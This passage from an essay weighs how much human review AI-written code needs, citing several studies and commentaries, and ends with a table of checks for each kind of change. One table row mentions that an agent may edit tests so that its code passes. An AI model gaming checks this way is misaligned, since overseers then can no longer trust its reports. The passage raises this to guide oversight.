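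Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) is also mainly concerned with responsibility. It argues that StrongDM's approach overturns the usual way of assigning responsibility for software, and that existing regulation isn't ready for this. A company can name someone as responsible for code that nobody has read, but that person would struggle to explain why the code was safe to release.

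Neither side has much evidence about actual failures. McCarthy and Lopopolo don't report how many faults reached users, and OWASP and Debian don't measure how many faults human review prevents. In Newman and colleagues' study, a team noticed the harm from an AI-written mail fix only after merging it. This incident supports OWASP's warning about code that merely looks correct, but it also supports Monperrus's doubts about how much reviewers catch, because the company uses human review.

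The two sides disagree much less when they discuss the same kind of change. OpenAI's team was building an internal product that it could repair within hours, whereas Debian's volunteers maintain an operating system that other organisations depend on. *Harness Engineering*, a commentary on Lopopolo's account with the same title, takes a middle position, arguing that tools should be used to direct human effort to where it matters most, not to eliminate it.

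### Matching the check to the change

The table below applies the break-even rule to common kinds of change. The recommendations are judgements, because no experiment has compared them directly. They assume that the existing tests run on every change and that an AI reviewer reads everything except edits made by a fixed rule. A change that fits several rows should get the strictest check in those rows, and a team should adjust the table when its own records show which changes cause problems.

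| Kind of change | What a person should check | Why |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Formatting, comments and spelling | A random sample each month | Errors are rare and usually cheap |
| Many edits made by one fixed rule | The rule and a few of its results | One check covers every edit |
| A prototype or an internal tool that is easy to repair | Whether it does the job, and the code before anyone relies on it | Most mistakes cost little at first |
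| Reorganised code that should behave as before | Any difference in behaviour that a test reveals | The old version shows what to expect |
| New tests | Every expected result, against the requirement | Tools can't tell whether it is right |
| Edits to existing tests, including deletions | Every edit, and the new requirement that explains it | An agent may have changed the test to make it pass |
| An ordinary feature or bug fix | The purpose, the boundary cases and any unexpected files | An AI reviewer may not know what the team wanted |
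| Build scripts, new dependencies and agents' instruction files | Every line | A small edit can affect all later work or let an attacker in |
| Prices, payments, personal data and access rights | Every line, by the author and a second person who knows the requirement | A fault can harm many people before anyone notices |
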